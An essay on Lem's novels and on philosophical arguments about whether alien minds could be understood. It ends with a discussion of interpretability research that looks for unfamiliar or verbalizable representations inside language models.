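The best-known statements of Lem's pessimism come from Hogarth, the narrator of *His Master's Voice*. Simons attributes Hogarth's phrase about cognitive universality and his comparison with a cathedral plan to Lem himself. Lem's own comments partly support this. When Csicsery-Ronay asked whether his genius characters were attempts at autobiography, Lem answered that their mental life was all his own, since he had nowhere else to get it from. But he added that books can be smarter than their authors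 and that geniuses such as Hogarth were half-illusions.

Lem also said that he chose his hero to suit the problem. Just as a patient with kidney trouble needs a urologist and not a cobbler, a problem as hard as the neutrino signal needed the best minds available. He made Hogarth brilliant so that readers wouldn't blame the failure on stupidity. That doesn't mean Lem shares Hogarth's opinions.

Csicsery-Ronay asked Lem about a similar case, the supercomputer Golem, who lectures humans on the future of intelligence in *Golem XIV*. He reminded Lem that Lem had once written that he believed a lot of what Golem says. Lem replied that Golem is merely supposing, and that he himself had merely supposed about Golem's suppositions.

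Hogarth also contradicts himself, since his comparison with burning books clashes with his faith in the Senders' foresight. Lem can't have believed both without some adjustment, so each opinion needs support from outside the novel before anyone attributes it to him. Hogarth's attack on cognitive universality has that support in the 2002 statement and the e-mail, but his faith in kindly Senders doesn't seem to have any. The opinions of Snaut, who is drunk for much of the time, and Grattenstrom need the same caution.

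### Simons and the charge of fatalism

Simons sorts stories of first contact into five types. In some, such as Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, the aliens speak English. In others, such as Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, the two sides fight first and learn that the war had no good cause only once they can talk. A third type relies on mathematics. In Carl Sagan's *Contact*, aliens send prime numbers, which lead scientists to the plan of a machine, but Simons objects that there is quite a gap between prime numbers and daily conversation. A fourth type uses telepathy or some mystical bond, as in Isaac Asimov's *Nemesis*, where a living planet communicates through the protagonist's daughter. Lem represents the fifth type, whose authors reject the assumption that humans and aliens will come to understand each other.

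The scheme is useful, but Simons attributes to all four of the other types the assumption that understanding will come, which doesn't fit the war stories very well. Haldeman's war, for example, lasts 1,143 years because the two species cannot communicate.

Simons thinks that Lem was right to attack the assumption but then went too far. He calls Lem's position fatalism and at first defines it as the view that people can never find the right questions to ask, so contact must fail. When he turns to the philosophy of science, he describes a fatalism "similar to that of Lem" as the view that there is no guarantee of finding a suitable framework. This second view is much weaker, and Simons holds it himself. He concludes that scientists may be able to build a framework for asking meaningful questions, but that this takes work and nobody can know beforehand whether it will succeed. Simons is therefore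 right to oppose the stronger view, which Lem expressed when he wrote to Swirski, but his objection doesn't apply to the weaker one.

He takes some of his examples of successful work from other novels. In Gregory Benford's *Cosm*, physicists accidentally make a shiny ball that fits none of their categories, measure everything about it because anything might matter, and end up founding a new field. In Liu Cixin's *Ball Lightning*, a scientist makes no progress for over a decade until somebody suggests that the lightning behaves like a giant electron. But Benford and Liu chose to have their scientists succeed, just as Lem chose to have his fail, so the novels are not evidence of how often such work succeeds.

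He does better when he turns to real laboratories, drawing on Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of molecular biology. Rheinberger describes how researchers set up experiments around something they can't yet define, which they know at first mainly by how it fails to behave as they expect. If they come to understand it, they can use it as a tool to investigate something else, as biologists came to use isotopes as labels.

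The crew in *Solaris* made some progress this way with the visitors, but solarists never managed it with the ocean, which seldom gave them the same result twice. Simons's remedy therefore works only if the object behaves consistently enough for an experiment to be worth repeating. A solarist could agree with everything he says about hard work and still object that solarists had been doing it for a hundred years.

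### Readers as solarists

Csicsery-Ronay looks for the same uncertainty in reading. His essay *The Book Is the Alien* (*Science Fiction Studies*, 1985) begins with the older idea of a rational cosmos, in which nature and human life both obeyed intelligible laws and were somehow fitted to each other. Modern physics, he says, describes a world that requires several contradictory interpretations. Physicists treat the electron, for example, as a wave in one experiment and a particle in another. The solarists' theories of the ocean contradict one another in a similar way, and so do critics' theories of the novel. In a line that Lin Xin quotes, Csicsery-Ronay concludes that "Readers of Solaris are Solarists, too." Lem mentioned the essay's title with approval in 2002.

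The comparison captures something that most readers of *Solaris* will recognize, but readers and characters lack answers for different reasons. Readers can't tell whether the X-ray beam or Sartorius's device ended the visits because Lem didn't decide, or didn't write it down, and there is nothing to find out beyond his pages. For the men on the station, something did end the visits, even if they never learn what, and one more experiment might have told them. A novel can have several good interpretations and no correct one, but that is no reason to think the same is true of an ocean.

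Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, think that even the solarists' ignorance is harder to describe than critics suppose. They argue that calling the ocean unknowable, as most commentators do, already fits it into a scheme, as the thing beyond our knowledge, and so fails to respect how alien it is. On their reading, Lem conveys its otherness through what happens to Kelvin's body. Kelvin misses the moment his capsule leaves the ship, and during the landing he knows his speed only from a gauge. On the station, he bites his fist until it bleeds. He describes the ocean in terms of blood, slime and bone, and repeatedly feels that something is present. At the end he seems to become one with the ocean, and he forgives it everything.

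The details are well chosen and change how one reads the early chapters. The paradox is less convincing. Someone who says she doesn't know what is in a locked box has not described its contents, and she would still be right if they turned out to be indescribable. A feeling of presence also can't do what the theories couldn't. In one passage the two philosophers quote, Kelvin feels eyes on his back, turns round and finds an empty room with a dark window. People have this feeling in empty houses too, so it is evidence that Kelvin is frightened, but very little evidence about the ocean.

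They also find it absurd that solarists list about three hundred forms that recur fairly regularly, when Kelvin says the ocean rarely repeats itself. But meteorologists do much the same when they name types of clouds, though no two clouds are alike.

### Language, and a misquotation

Doubinsky argues that language fails in *Solaris*. He starts with the landing, when Kelvin calls the station and hears static, then a deep hum, and finally an automatic voice. When Kelvin finds Snaut, Snaut recoils and says he doesn't know him. Doubinsky thinks science fails as conversation does, because it also has to put things into words. He compares the ocean's formations to Linear A, the undeciphered script of ancient Crete. He reads Kelvin's decision to stay as an existentialist choice, like that of Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who keeps pushing his rock uphill without hope and is happy.

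Snaut, though, understands every word that Kelvin says. He is afraid that Kelvin may be a visitor, and a better vocabulary wouldn't tell him whether Kelvin is one. Linear A is also a poor model of the unspeakable. (Doubinsky says that Arthur Evans found it in the 1950s, but Evans died in 1941.) It was written by human beings who kept accounts, and scholars can't read it because they have too few texts and no translation of any of them. Since scholars have failed for a century to read a script written by our own species, our failure to read something is not a sign that its author was beyond our understanding.

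Balcerzan noticed in 1975 that language does not fail everywhere in the novel. When Kelvin reads in the library, the terms multiply and break down, and no name for the visitors seems adequate. When the novel describes events, the prose becomes plain again. A pilot's log, for example, gives the time, the altitude and the visibility in metres, and is easy to follow. The solarists' language fails far more when they try to say what the ocean is than when they report what it does. This pattern fits a science that has good observations but no theory better than it fits a general breakdown of language.

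Lem wrote on the flyleaf that he did not completely understand *Solaris*. Balcerzan also suggests that by this Lem meant he did not completely approve of the language in which it was written. Lem may have meant that, but the wording is Balcerzan's paraphrase. Lin Xin, citing Balcerzan fifty years later, reports it as something Lem said.

### The ocean as a brain

Lin Xin reads the planet as a metaphor for the human brain. Both have hemispheres, and the ocean is rippled and gluey, like the brain. Lin admits that this resemblance is too obvious to prove much and that the ocean in the novel has no nervous system. The argument therefore depends more on the idea of a black box, which in cybernetics is a system that one can study only through its inputs and outputs. According to Lin, the ocean and the brain are both black boxes. In *Summa Technologiae* Lem remarks that the brain is the device closest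 to us in the universe, and that we still don't know how it knows things.

Some details of the plot seem to support reading the ocean as a picture of a human brain. Harey's dress, with its useless buttons, is as vague as a mental image. The huge infant that the pilot Berton saw moved as if somebody were testing what its hands and face could do, which Lin compares to the way people turn shapes over in their minds. But the ocean can handle material from human brains without being a picture of one.

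The reading also weakens an argument that Lin accepts. If we can't understand the ocean because it evolved differently, as Lem's e-mail implies, then we should understand the human brain better, since it evolved as we did. If we understand our own brains no better, then different evolution doesn't explain why we can't understand the ocean. One's own consciousness and the alien one may well both be strange, as Lin wants, but probably not for the same reason.

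### Aliens, science or humans?

These critics differ most over what the novels are about. Balcerzan thinks they are about humans. He takes Snaut's remark that "We are only seeking Man" as the key sentence of *Solaris*, and finds in it the moral problem of whether we do wrong when we kill even the thought of another person. Rodnianskaia's interest in Hogarth's faith in his Senders is also ethical. Geier's view that the ocean reflects human limits is similar.

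Reading the ocean as a mirror of the human characters explains only part of *Solaris*. The ocean was steadying its planet's orbit before any human arrived, and the symmetriads Giese describes resemble nothing that people brought with them. When Kelvin holds out his glove at the end, the wave leaves a film of air around it, and nothing in his conscience explains why. Lem didn't need these details to make Kelvin face his past, though Harey's large role suggests that the book is also about more than the ocean.

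Solaristics may also stand for science in general, as its library and quarrelling specialists suggest. Muntius offers a version of this reading in the novel when he argues that solaristics is a religion in disguise. *Lem's, Tarkovsky's, and Soderbergh's Solaris*, an essay on the three versions, suggests that both film-makers took Muntius's theory seriously, whereas Lem kept the ocean truly alien. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode give the best reason to doubt that solaristics represents all science: science works perfectly well elsewhere in the book, carrying Kelvin across space and landing him safely while he sits unable to move, and solaristics has trouble with only one object. They go too far only when they call solaristics an inhuman science because it relies on machines and its practitioners stay indoors, since Giese and more than a hundred others died out on the ocean.

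Lem's own description of *Solaris* is fairly accurate. The novel is chiefly about an encounter with something alien, and the scientists and the lovers are there so that it can happen. No alien ever appears in *His Master's Voice*, and most of its pages are about how scientists argue, hope and deceive themselves when they cannot test their ideas. The reading that focuses on science therefore fits that novel better. Lem said the main point of *Fiasco* was the distrust between rivals, which is a fact about politics on Earth. Critics who extend the lesson of *Solaris* to all three books, as Simons does, make the novels seem more alike than they are.

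In his 1986 interview with Csicsery-Ronay, however, Lem said that he had deliberately put a story about an expedition in search of strange African ants into the "Crystal Ball" chapter of *Fiasco*, because the story's problem turns out to be insoluble in a way similar to the novel's climax. So he did think of the climax as insoluble, and not only as a failure of trust. But he also gave the crew a telescope, a hidden ship and a priest who kept telling them to wait, and they never found out what they would have learned by waiting.

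## Whether a mind could be beyond understanding in principle

Lem told Swirski that contact with other intelligences was impossible, but he never showed that one species couldn't learn another's concepts. Some philosophers have given reasons to think that a mind, or part of one, might always be beyond our understanding. Others have argued that nobody could have grounds for believing in a mind that was completely beyond it. Most of them were writing about other problems, so one has to check how far their arguments apply to the novels.

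### The bat's experience

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) chose the bat because few people doubt that it has experiences, and because it navigates by a sense that people lack.

1. A creature is conscious only if there is something it is like to be that creature.
2. To form any conception of what that is, one has to take up the creature's point of view, at least roughly.
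3. People imagine things with material from their own experience, and a bat's sonar resembles none of their senses.
4. There are therefore facts about the bat's experience that people cannot conceive.

Nagel argues that someone who pictures himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, has imagined only how it would be for him to behave like a bat. He answers readers who suspect that there is nothing more to know by describing Martians who cannot imagine human experience. If the Martians decided that humans had no definite experiences, only a few vague states such as appetite, we would know from our own experience that they were wrong.

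The third premise is the weakest, and Nagel qualifies it in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and he suggests that this experience might give one a rough idea of sonar. He also proposes that we develop concepts for describing the structure of an experience to creatures who can't have it, though he expects such descriptions to leave something out.

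Nagel's argument applies only to subjective experience. He sees no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works, and he thinks a Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event. Most of the questions that defeated the solarists were also physical, such as how the ocean steadied its planet and what made a symmetriad collapse, and answering them doesn't require sharing the ocean's point of view. Understanding a purpose doesn't always require it either. Zoologists know that bats shriek to locate insects without knowing how the echo feels to a bat. If Nagel is right, the solarists could have completed their science and still not known what it is like to be the ocean, supposing it is like anything.

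Nagel also makes a broader claim in passing, that there are "facts beyond the reach of human concepts". He distinguishes facts that humans never will grasp from facts that they never could, even if the species lasted forever. His example is transfinite numbers, the sizes of infinite sets, which would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. Since Cantor did discover them, the example shows only that something can be true before anyone is able to think it, not that some truths are permanently out of reach.

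### Cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued for a permanent limit on understanding in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property.

1. Minds are biological products, and their limits differ. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and a human can grasp things that a monkey can't.
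2. Human minds therefore probably have limits too, and what lies beyond them may be perfectly natural.
3. Introspection acquaints people with consciousness but not with the brain. Perception shows them the brain but not consciousness, and theories built on what they perceive never bring consciousness in.
4. Humans are therefore closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

The first two steps make closure possible, but only the third gives a reason to expect it in a particular case. Hogarth's comparison of the signal with a cathedral plan sent to australopithecines relies only on the first two. To conclude that humans can never read the signal, he would need to survey the ways people form concepts and explain why none of them could lead to what the Senders described. He could hardly do that because, unlike McGinn, he doesn't know what he would be trying to explain.

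Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey doesn't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer. By this standard Hogarth is not like an australopithecine, because he can ask what the signal describes and criticize his colleagues' answers. But the objection is not decisive, because anyone can ask what it is like to be a bat without getting any closer to knowing. Hogarth's question is also so general that one can ask it of any text. If the scientists did lack a concept, they might have noticed only when they needed to ask something more specific, and the Project never got that far.

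### A science with other questions

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Rescher argues that thinking creatures need not develop natural science as we know it, because a science depends on the constitution and culture of those who practise it. Aliens with different bodies and societies would have a different science, and we must presume that we could not reach it from our own position. It could differ in its questions as well as its answers. A species living in murky water might never ask about the stars, and might have an elaborate theory of eddies that nobody on land has needed. Scientists who ask different questions may have no competing answers that an experiment could decide between.

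Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently from us, and might have technology without theories to explain it. Technology without theory is possible, since people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, wonder whether an alien planet would have any scientists.

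This offers a new explanation of one failure in *Solaris*. If the ocean had a technique but no theory, it had no thoughts about the universe for the solarists to find in their recordings, and their failure is not evidence about the limits of human understanding. They would have needed to ask a better question, and Simons thinks scientists can sometimes work their way towards one.

Rescher's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He compares alien science to the science of our own remote future, which we can't reach now either. But our descendants may reach it through a long series of steps, each of which makes sense to the people who take it. The comparison therefore gives us reason to think that we couldn't understand an alien textbook on the day it arrived, but not that people would still be baffled after studying it for a thousand years.

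### Davidson against alien concepts

Donald Davidson took the opposite side in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), arguing that nobody could ever establish that another mind had concepts wholly unlike ours.

1. Having a set of concepts goes with having a language, so wholly alien concepts would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To treat sounds or marks as language, we must credit their author with many precise beliefs and intentions.
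3. We can work out such precise beliefs only by interpreting what the speaker says.
4. We can start interpreting only by assuming that most of what the speaker holds true is true.
5. If interpretation failed completely, we would therefore have no grounds for calling the activity a language, or for crediting its author with alien concepts.

Philosophers call the assumption in the fourth step the principle of charity. Davidson illustrates it with two friends watching a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have mistaken the boat, or she may use the word "yawl" differently. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, a different use of the word is more likely, but her friend can work this out only because he assumes she is right about nearly everything else. If she were a complete stranger, he would know neither her beliefs nor the meanings of her words,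 and would have to assume they broadly agreed before he could begin interpreting her.

Davidson considers a possible objection to his conclusion. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. A Saturnian could then tell us that the Plutonians have a language we will never understand. Davidson replies that we would begin to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. Perhaps we would, but if the Saturnian's reports on other matters had proved accurate for years, we would have fair grounds for believing this one too, much like the grounds on which people blind from birth believe in colours.

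Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, accepts Davidson's attack on relativism but argues that Davidson's principle of translatability conflicts with how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A two-year-old can't put a sentence about mortgages into her own words, yet her parents are speaking a language, and she will eventually speak it too. This example counts against Hogarth as well as Davidson, because the child's own language will grow until it can express what it once couldn't.

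Davidson's conclusion also concerns what we could have grounds to say, not what exists. Nagel's Martians could be entirely justified in doubting that we have rich experiences and still be wrong. There may be minds that no human could ever identify as minds, and a pessimist can believe in them without being able to identify an example.

### What licenses calling the ocean a mind?

The solarists thought they had found a mind beyond understanding. Davidson would ask why they called the ocean a mind at all if they had interpreted nothing it did. If they had interpreted something, then it was not completely beyond understanding. Sobota (2022), in *Akcenty filozoficzne w prozie Stanisława Lema*, quotes a passage of the novel that raises the same doubt, first about whether the processes on Solaris count as thinking, and then about whether a mountain is just a very big stone. Sobota adds that a being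 that has never met another mind may not be able to respond sensibly to an attempt at contact. That would also defeat Davidson's method, which needs a speaker who accepts some sentences as true.

One can reply that partial evidence of purpose is enough. Davidson's argument concerns language and precise beliefs, but people reasonably conclude that a cat beside a mousehole wants a mouse, even though cats have no language. Saying that the ocean corrects its planet's orbit in order to survive is already a small interpretation. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, because he thinks we can make sense of such a failure when most of the rest succeeds. But most attempts to interpret the ocean have failed, and the explanation of the orbit is only a modest success.

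The orbit alone could still be the work of something like a thermostat. In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a better sign of purpose, the ability to reach the same end by a different route. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed in the way, but Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposes a related test in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), which is whether a creature solves new and hard problems quickly. He denies that corals are intelligent, although they build on a larger scale than the people who built the pyramids, because evolution found their method over an immense time.

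The ocean may have evolved its control of the orbit as slowly as corals evolved their reefs. By Minsky's test, the visitors are better evidence of intelligence. The ocean can't have had human memories before humans came, yet soon after the X-rays it was turning them into people who could walk and talk. Either it had solved a new problem fast, or it had applied an old copying process to new material, as mimoids copy whatever is nearby. To find out which, the crew would have had to obstruct the process and see whether the ocean found a way around the obstruction.

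The visitors' flaws are not evidence that the ocean thinks in alien concepts. Harey's dress has buttons but no opening, and a human tailor working from a bad photograph might have made the same one. The ocean may have wrongly believed that people make dresses this way, or it may have had no concept of a dress and copied a shape. Davidson argues that nothing can force us to decide whether a difference lies in beliefs or in concepts, and nothing Kelvin observes settles the question here.

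In the Spanish-language study *Las razones del silencio cósmico*, Bąk (2024) begins with three sceptical claims attributed to the Greek sophist Gorgias: nothing exists; if anything did, nobody could know it; and if somebody could, he couldn't communicate it. Applied to the apparent absence of aliens, these claims mean that there may be none, that we may fail to recognize them, or that we may recognize them but be unable to communicate with them. She takes *Fiasco* as a failure of recognition, since the Quintans send intelligible messages but Tempe doesn't recognize the Quintans when he sees them. She takes *Solaris* as a failure of communication, since the solarists know that the ocean is alive but can't talk to it.

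The contrast is useful, though Tempe's mistake is smaller than it suggests. The crew never doubted that Quinta had inhabitants, but Tempe failed to connect the mounds with the senders of the messages. Bąk explains the mistake with an idea from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, that we see a creature as alive by automatically comparing its body with our own. This may be why Tempe walked past the mounds. But the solarists decided that the ocean was alive although it had no limbs, nerves or cells, so people can also recognize life by reasoning about what it does.

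In *Conjectures about Extraterrestrials*, Hövelmann (2009) argues that we might not identify aliens as agents if we knew nothing about their bodies, surroundings or abilities, but that sound evidence of an advanced technology would justify conjectures about all three. His argument applies to Quinta, where the satellites were plainly manufactured. It helps less with the neutrino signal, because nobody knows whether technology produced it. Ćirković thinks we can surely regard the signal as an artefact, but he also allows for a natural source, so "artefact" can only be a label for something astronomers should look for.

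### Sharing numbers

Even an observer who has correctly recognized a mind needs a starting point for understanding it. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post on a paper by the philosopher André Kukla, describes the central worry that aliens might differ from us so much in biology, culture and history that we would lack the common ground needed to learn their language. The usual suggestion is to start with mathematics, and Minsky gives a reason to expect that aliens would have it.

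1. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials.
2. To cope well with these limits, it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals.
3. Evolution tries relatively simple ideas before complicated ones, and some simple ideas, such as arithmetic, have no equally simple alternatives.
4. Intelligent aliens will therefore arrive at some of the same ideas as humans.
5. They and we will be able to converse, provided that they want to cooperate.

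His evidence for the third step includes an experiment with Turing machines, the simple rule-following devices that mathematicians use to define computation. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand in order, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. He also points out that small changes break arithmetic. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3, so arithmetic could no longer be used to keep track of a flock of sheep.

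The experiment is suggestive, but a Turing machine works with separate marks on a tape, so it is likely to discover counting early. An ocean that has never had two of anything might not discover it early. Minsky could answer that no creature learns without dividing the world into things. The fifty features of a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a mind that didn't group features into objects would never meet the same situation twice. This is a good argument that the ocean must sort its experience somehow, but it doesn't show that the ocean counts.

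In 1960, the year before *Solaris* appeared, the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published *Lincos*, a design for a language that could be taught by radio to listeners who shared nothing with the sender except the ability to reason. The lessons begin with bursts of pulses that stand for numbers. Each new signal then appears between numbers in many examples, until the listener works out that it means "greater than", "equals" or "plus". Later lessons introduce logic and units of time, and then conversations between imaginary speakers.

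Any list of examples fits more than one rule. A listener might take "plus" to mean ordinary addition up to a million and always zero after that. But Minsky's argument suggests that sender and listener would both try the simpler rule first. Lincos is also full of the redundancy that Hogarth's signal seems to lack, so a listener who guesses wrongly will probably find out a few examples later. If the Senders had written this way, the Project could at least have checked its readings. Hogarth's own objection was that pure mathematics can convey only that the sender exists.

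In Lincos, Freudenthal tried to use conversations to get from numbers to what somebody wants. In one of them, a speaker asks which number, multiplied by 4, gives 10. When the other answers 10/4, the first calls this bad, but 5/2 is good. A listener who knows arithmetic can see that both answers are correct because the fractions are equal, and must guess that the speakers prefer fractions in their lowest terms. Arithmetic doesn't supply the reason for this preference, which a human pupil would learn from a teacher. The listener has to make this step early in Lincos, largely by guesswork.

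Receivers might find a message easier to interpret if they could experiment with it. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, considers including computer programs in a transmission. Hogarth's colleagues could only replay the same digits, but receivers running a program could change its input and see what happens. They would first have to recognize the program and build something to run it on, and like the makers of Frog Eggs, they might still not learn what it was for.

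### Sharing purposes

Minsky argues that every intelligence needs the concept of a goal, but two minds can share that concept without having the same goals or knowing each other's. Bąk cites four conditions for communication from the Lem scholar Hubert Kowalewski. The two parties must be able to perceive each other, one must send a message in a code the other understands, the other must interpret it and answer intelligibly, and they must continue until both think they have achieved what they wanted. Bąk doubts that any of these conditions is met in *Solaris*. In *Fiasco*, the crew and the Quintans seem to meet all four when they arrange for an envoy to land, but the crew knows of no reason for the Quintans to agree other than the crew's threat.

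This case doesn't refute Minsky's conclusion, because he assumed that both sides wanted to cooperate. He also concedes that beings who had evolved far beyond us might have concerns we couldn't follow, though they might still keep account of space and time as we do. We can infer a little about purposes from his point about limited resources, since a civilization will usually want to keep what it needs to achieve its other aims. The Quintans' defence of their moon was therefore predictable, and we can learn little from it about what else they wanted.

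### What is left of the four failures

The arguments concern different ways of failing to understand a mind, so some that look opposed are compatible. For example, Nagel and Minsky could both be right about an alien that does arithmetic as we do but has experiences we can't imagine.

| Argument | What it supports | What it rules out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel on experience | Missing concepts, for what another creature's experience is like | Leaves open whether we can detect the mind, decode its messages and learn its purposes |
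| McGinn on closure | The possibility of permanently missing concepts | Doesn't show that any alien mind or message is an example |
| Rescher on alien science | Failure to decode, and concepts missing at first | Leaves open whether long study could supply them |
| Davidson on translation | Doubt about whether a mind is present when nobody can interpret anything it does | If sound, rules out having grounds to say that a mind has wholly alien concepts, but not that such a mind exists |
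| Minsky on shared ideas | Some shared concepts among evolved problem-solvers | Makes a total lack of shared concepts unlikely, but leaves most purposes unknown |
| Freudenthal's Lincos | Decoding, when the sender wants to teach | Can't rule out a failure to decode a message written for someone else, or to understand why anybody sent it |

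## What experiments on AI models can and cannot read

Lem's ocean is imaginary, but researchers can now examine the inner workings of real artificial systems whose behaviour they only partly understand. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the model's answer.

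*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) opens with *Solaris* and asks whether a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which it calls xeno-representations. It doesn't report finding one, but it argues that they could exist and sketches a way to look for them. The paper describes Lem's ocean as sentient, which the solarists never established. Its question about models doesn't depend on sentience, because a model can represent something, in the sense of keeping track of it and using it, whether or not the model has a mind.

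### Four meanings of "alien"

Pierucci and colleagues separate several senses in which writers on AI use the word "alien". It can mean that a system has a strange mix of capabilities, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki used the phrase "an alien mind" in roughly this sense. It can also mean that a system has goals unlike ours, perhaps behind a humanlike persona, or that it produces ideas people were unlikely to have, such as a line of research that no existing group would propose but that makes sense once stated.

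None of the first three senses requires that people lack a concept. A burglar and a householder have opposed goals but understand each other, and a proof that astonishes mathematicians may soon be taught in their lectures. Only in the fourth sense does a model use distinctions that match no human concept, so that people lack the concepts to understand it, like the dog watching the accountant.

Pierucci and colleagues define this sense with sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as the difference between French and Spanish. X contains the rest (X = M \ H). The definition leaves open whether X has any members.

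It also leaves open whether a member of X has to stay there. Pierucci and colleagues introduce their question as being about concepts people may be incapable of having, but they define X by the concepts people have available, and they hope research will lead, where possible, to "eventual semantic understanding". A member of X could therefore move to H once people acquired the concept, as they did with radioactivity, which the eighteenth-century physician knew nothing about. Finding a xeno-representation would show only that people lack a concept now.

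### Counting properties

The formal argument for X treats any set of a model's internal states as a property. Scientists describe properties with finite strings of symbols, which could all go in a single numbered list. If a model had infinitely many possible states, then by Georg Cantor's theorem it would have more properties than there are places on the list, so some properties would have no description. A real computer has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties. One could in principle describe each property by listing its states, but most of the lists would be far too long to use.

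A small example shows how little this establishes. Three units that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A property either includes or excludes each state, so there are 2^8 = 256 properties. A few are natural, such as "the first unit is on" or "an odd number of units are on". Most are arbitrary collections of states that nothing about the units gives us a reason to group together. With four units there are 65,536 properties, and with ten the number has more than three hundred digits.

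Three light switches in a hallway also have 256 properties, though nobody thinks they have concepts. The count depends only on the number of states, so it is the same for a trained network, a network of the same size filled with random numbers, and a long enough row of switches. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They say that most properties are arbitrary groupings of states, and that a property counts as a representation only if the model reliably uses it. We therefore can't conclude from the count that a model uses even one property that people can't name.

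Another weakness of the infinite version is that no real network could use a property with no finite description. A network consists of a finite list of numbers and some rules for combining them, and writing these out describes any property the network computes. The length of a description still matters, because a printout of a billion numbers isn't a concept. But Cantor's theorem has no bearing on how long a description people can learn to understand.

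### What a search with human labels finds

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument about method. Researchers who want to know where a model represents truth usually collect true and false sentences, record the model's activations, and train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. This works only for distinctions they already know how to label. Other methods find patterns without labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can name them.

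Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar representations in AI models, even though the space of possible representations is vast. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. The findings may reflect where researchers looked more than what is there, since a search limited to known kinds of representation won't turn up new ones.

The argument removes one reason to think X is empty, but it gives no reason to think X has members, since the birdwatcher's wood may contain only the species on the list. Pierucci and colleagues also expect language models' concepts to overlap largely with human ones, because the models learn mostly from human writing.

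### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it again, measure when it is active, and change it with predictable results. To interpret it, they must also say which distinction it encodes. They might identify a representation without being able to interpret it, much as Mendel could predict how his peas would inherit their colour without knowing what the hereditary "factors" were made of.

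The proposed search therefore starts with the model instead of a human concept. A candidate structure must appear reliably in a range of contexts, and changing it must alter the model's output in a specific way that random changes of the same size do not. Researchers should choose candidates on one set of data and test them on another, so that they don't mistake a chance result for a real one. Finally, the available labels must fit the structure badly or keep changing while the structure stays the same.

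The last requirement is much weaker than the others, because a label can fail for several reasons. The structure may mix two ordinary concepts, the researchers may not have thought of the right word, or people may have no suitable concept. Repeated failure doesn't show whether the word has been overlooked or the concept doesn't exist, just as the Project's failure didn't show that the signal was beyond human understanding. Interpretability researchers are still better off than Hogarth, because they can test each proposed label by using it to predict when the structure will become active in new text.

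Pierucci and colleagues also describe hypothetical examples of what a search might find. Their names for these, which include "symmetroid", "mycelioid" and "xenofold", recall the mimoids and symmetriads, though Giese had seen the shapes he named. The "echoid" makes widely separated words more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues note that human language can describe this completely, so by their own definition the echoid doesn't belong in X.

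### What a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have measured how much of a model's activity can be read as words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculated how a small change in a model's activations would affect its chance of producing each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, at that point in the text or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand samples of text to get a direction in the activations for each word. Together, these directions form what they call the Jacobian lens. Applying the lens partway through the model's computation gives a ranked list of words that the model is in a position to say, including many it never says.

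In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and while it was working out the answer, the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across fifty two-step questions like this one, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

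Gurnee and colleagues call the word directions and their combinations, usually of no more than 25 at a time, the J-space. To test whether this part of the activations has a special role, they measured the model's representation of various concepts by other means and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They swapped each part separately. In the first task below, the model had to name an item it had been asked to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second task, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

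| Task | Swapping the word directions themselves | Swapping the part inside the J-space | Swapping the part outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% |

In the naming task, the part inside the J-space typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the concept's representation, yet it accounted for nearly all of the effect. Much of the remaining effect also passed through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues stopped the concept from re-entering it, the 5 per cent fell to zero and the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

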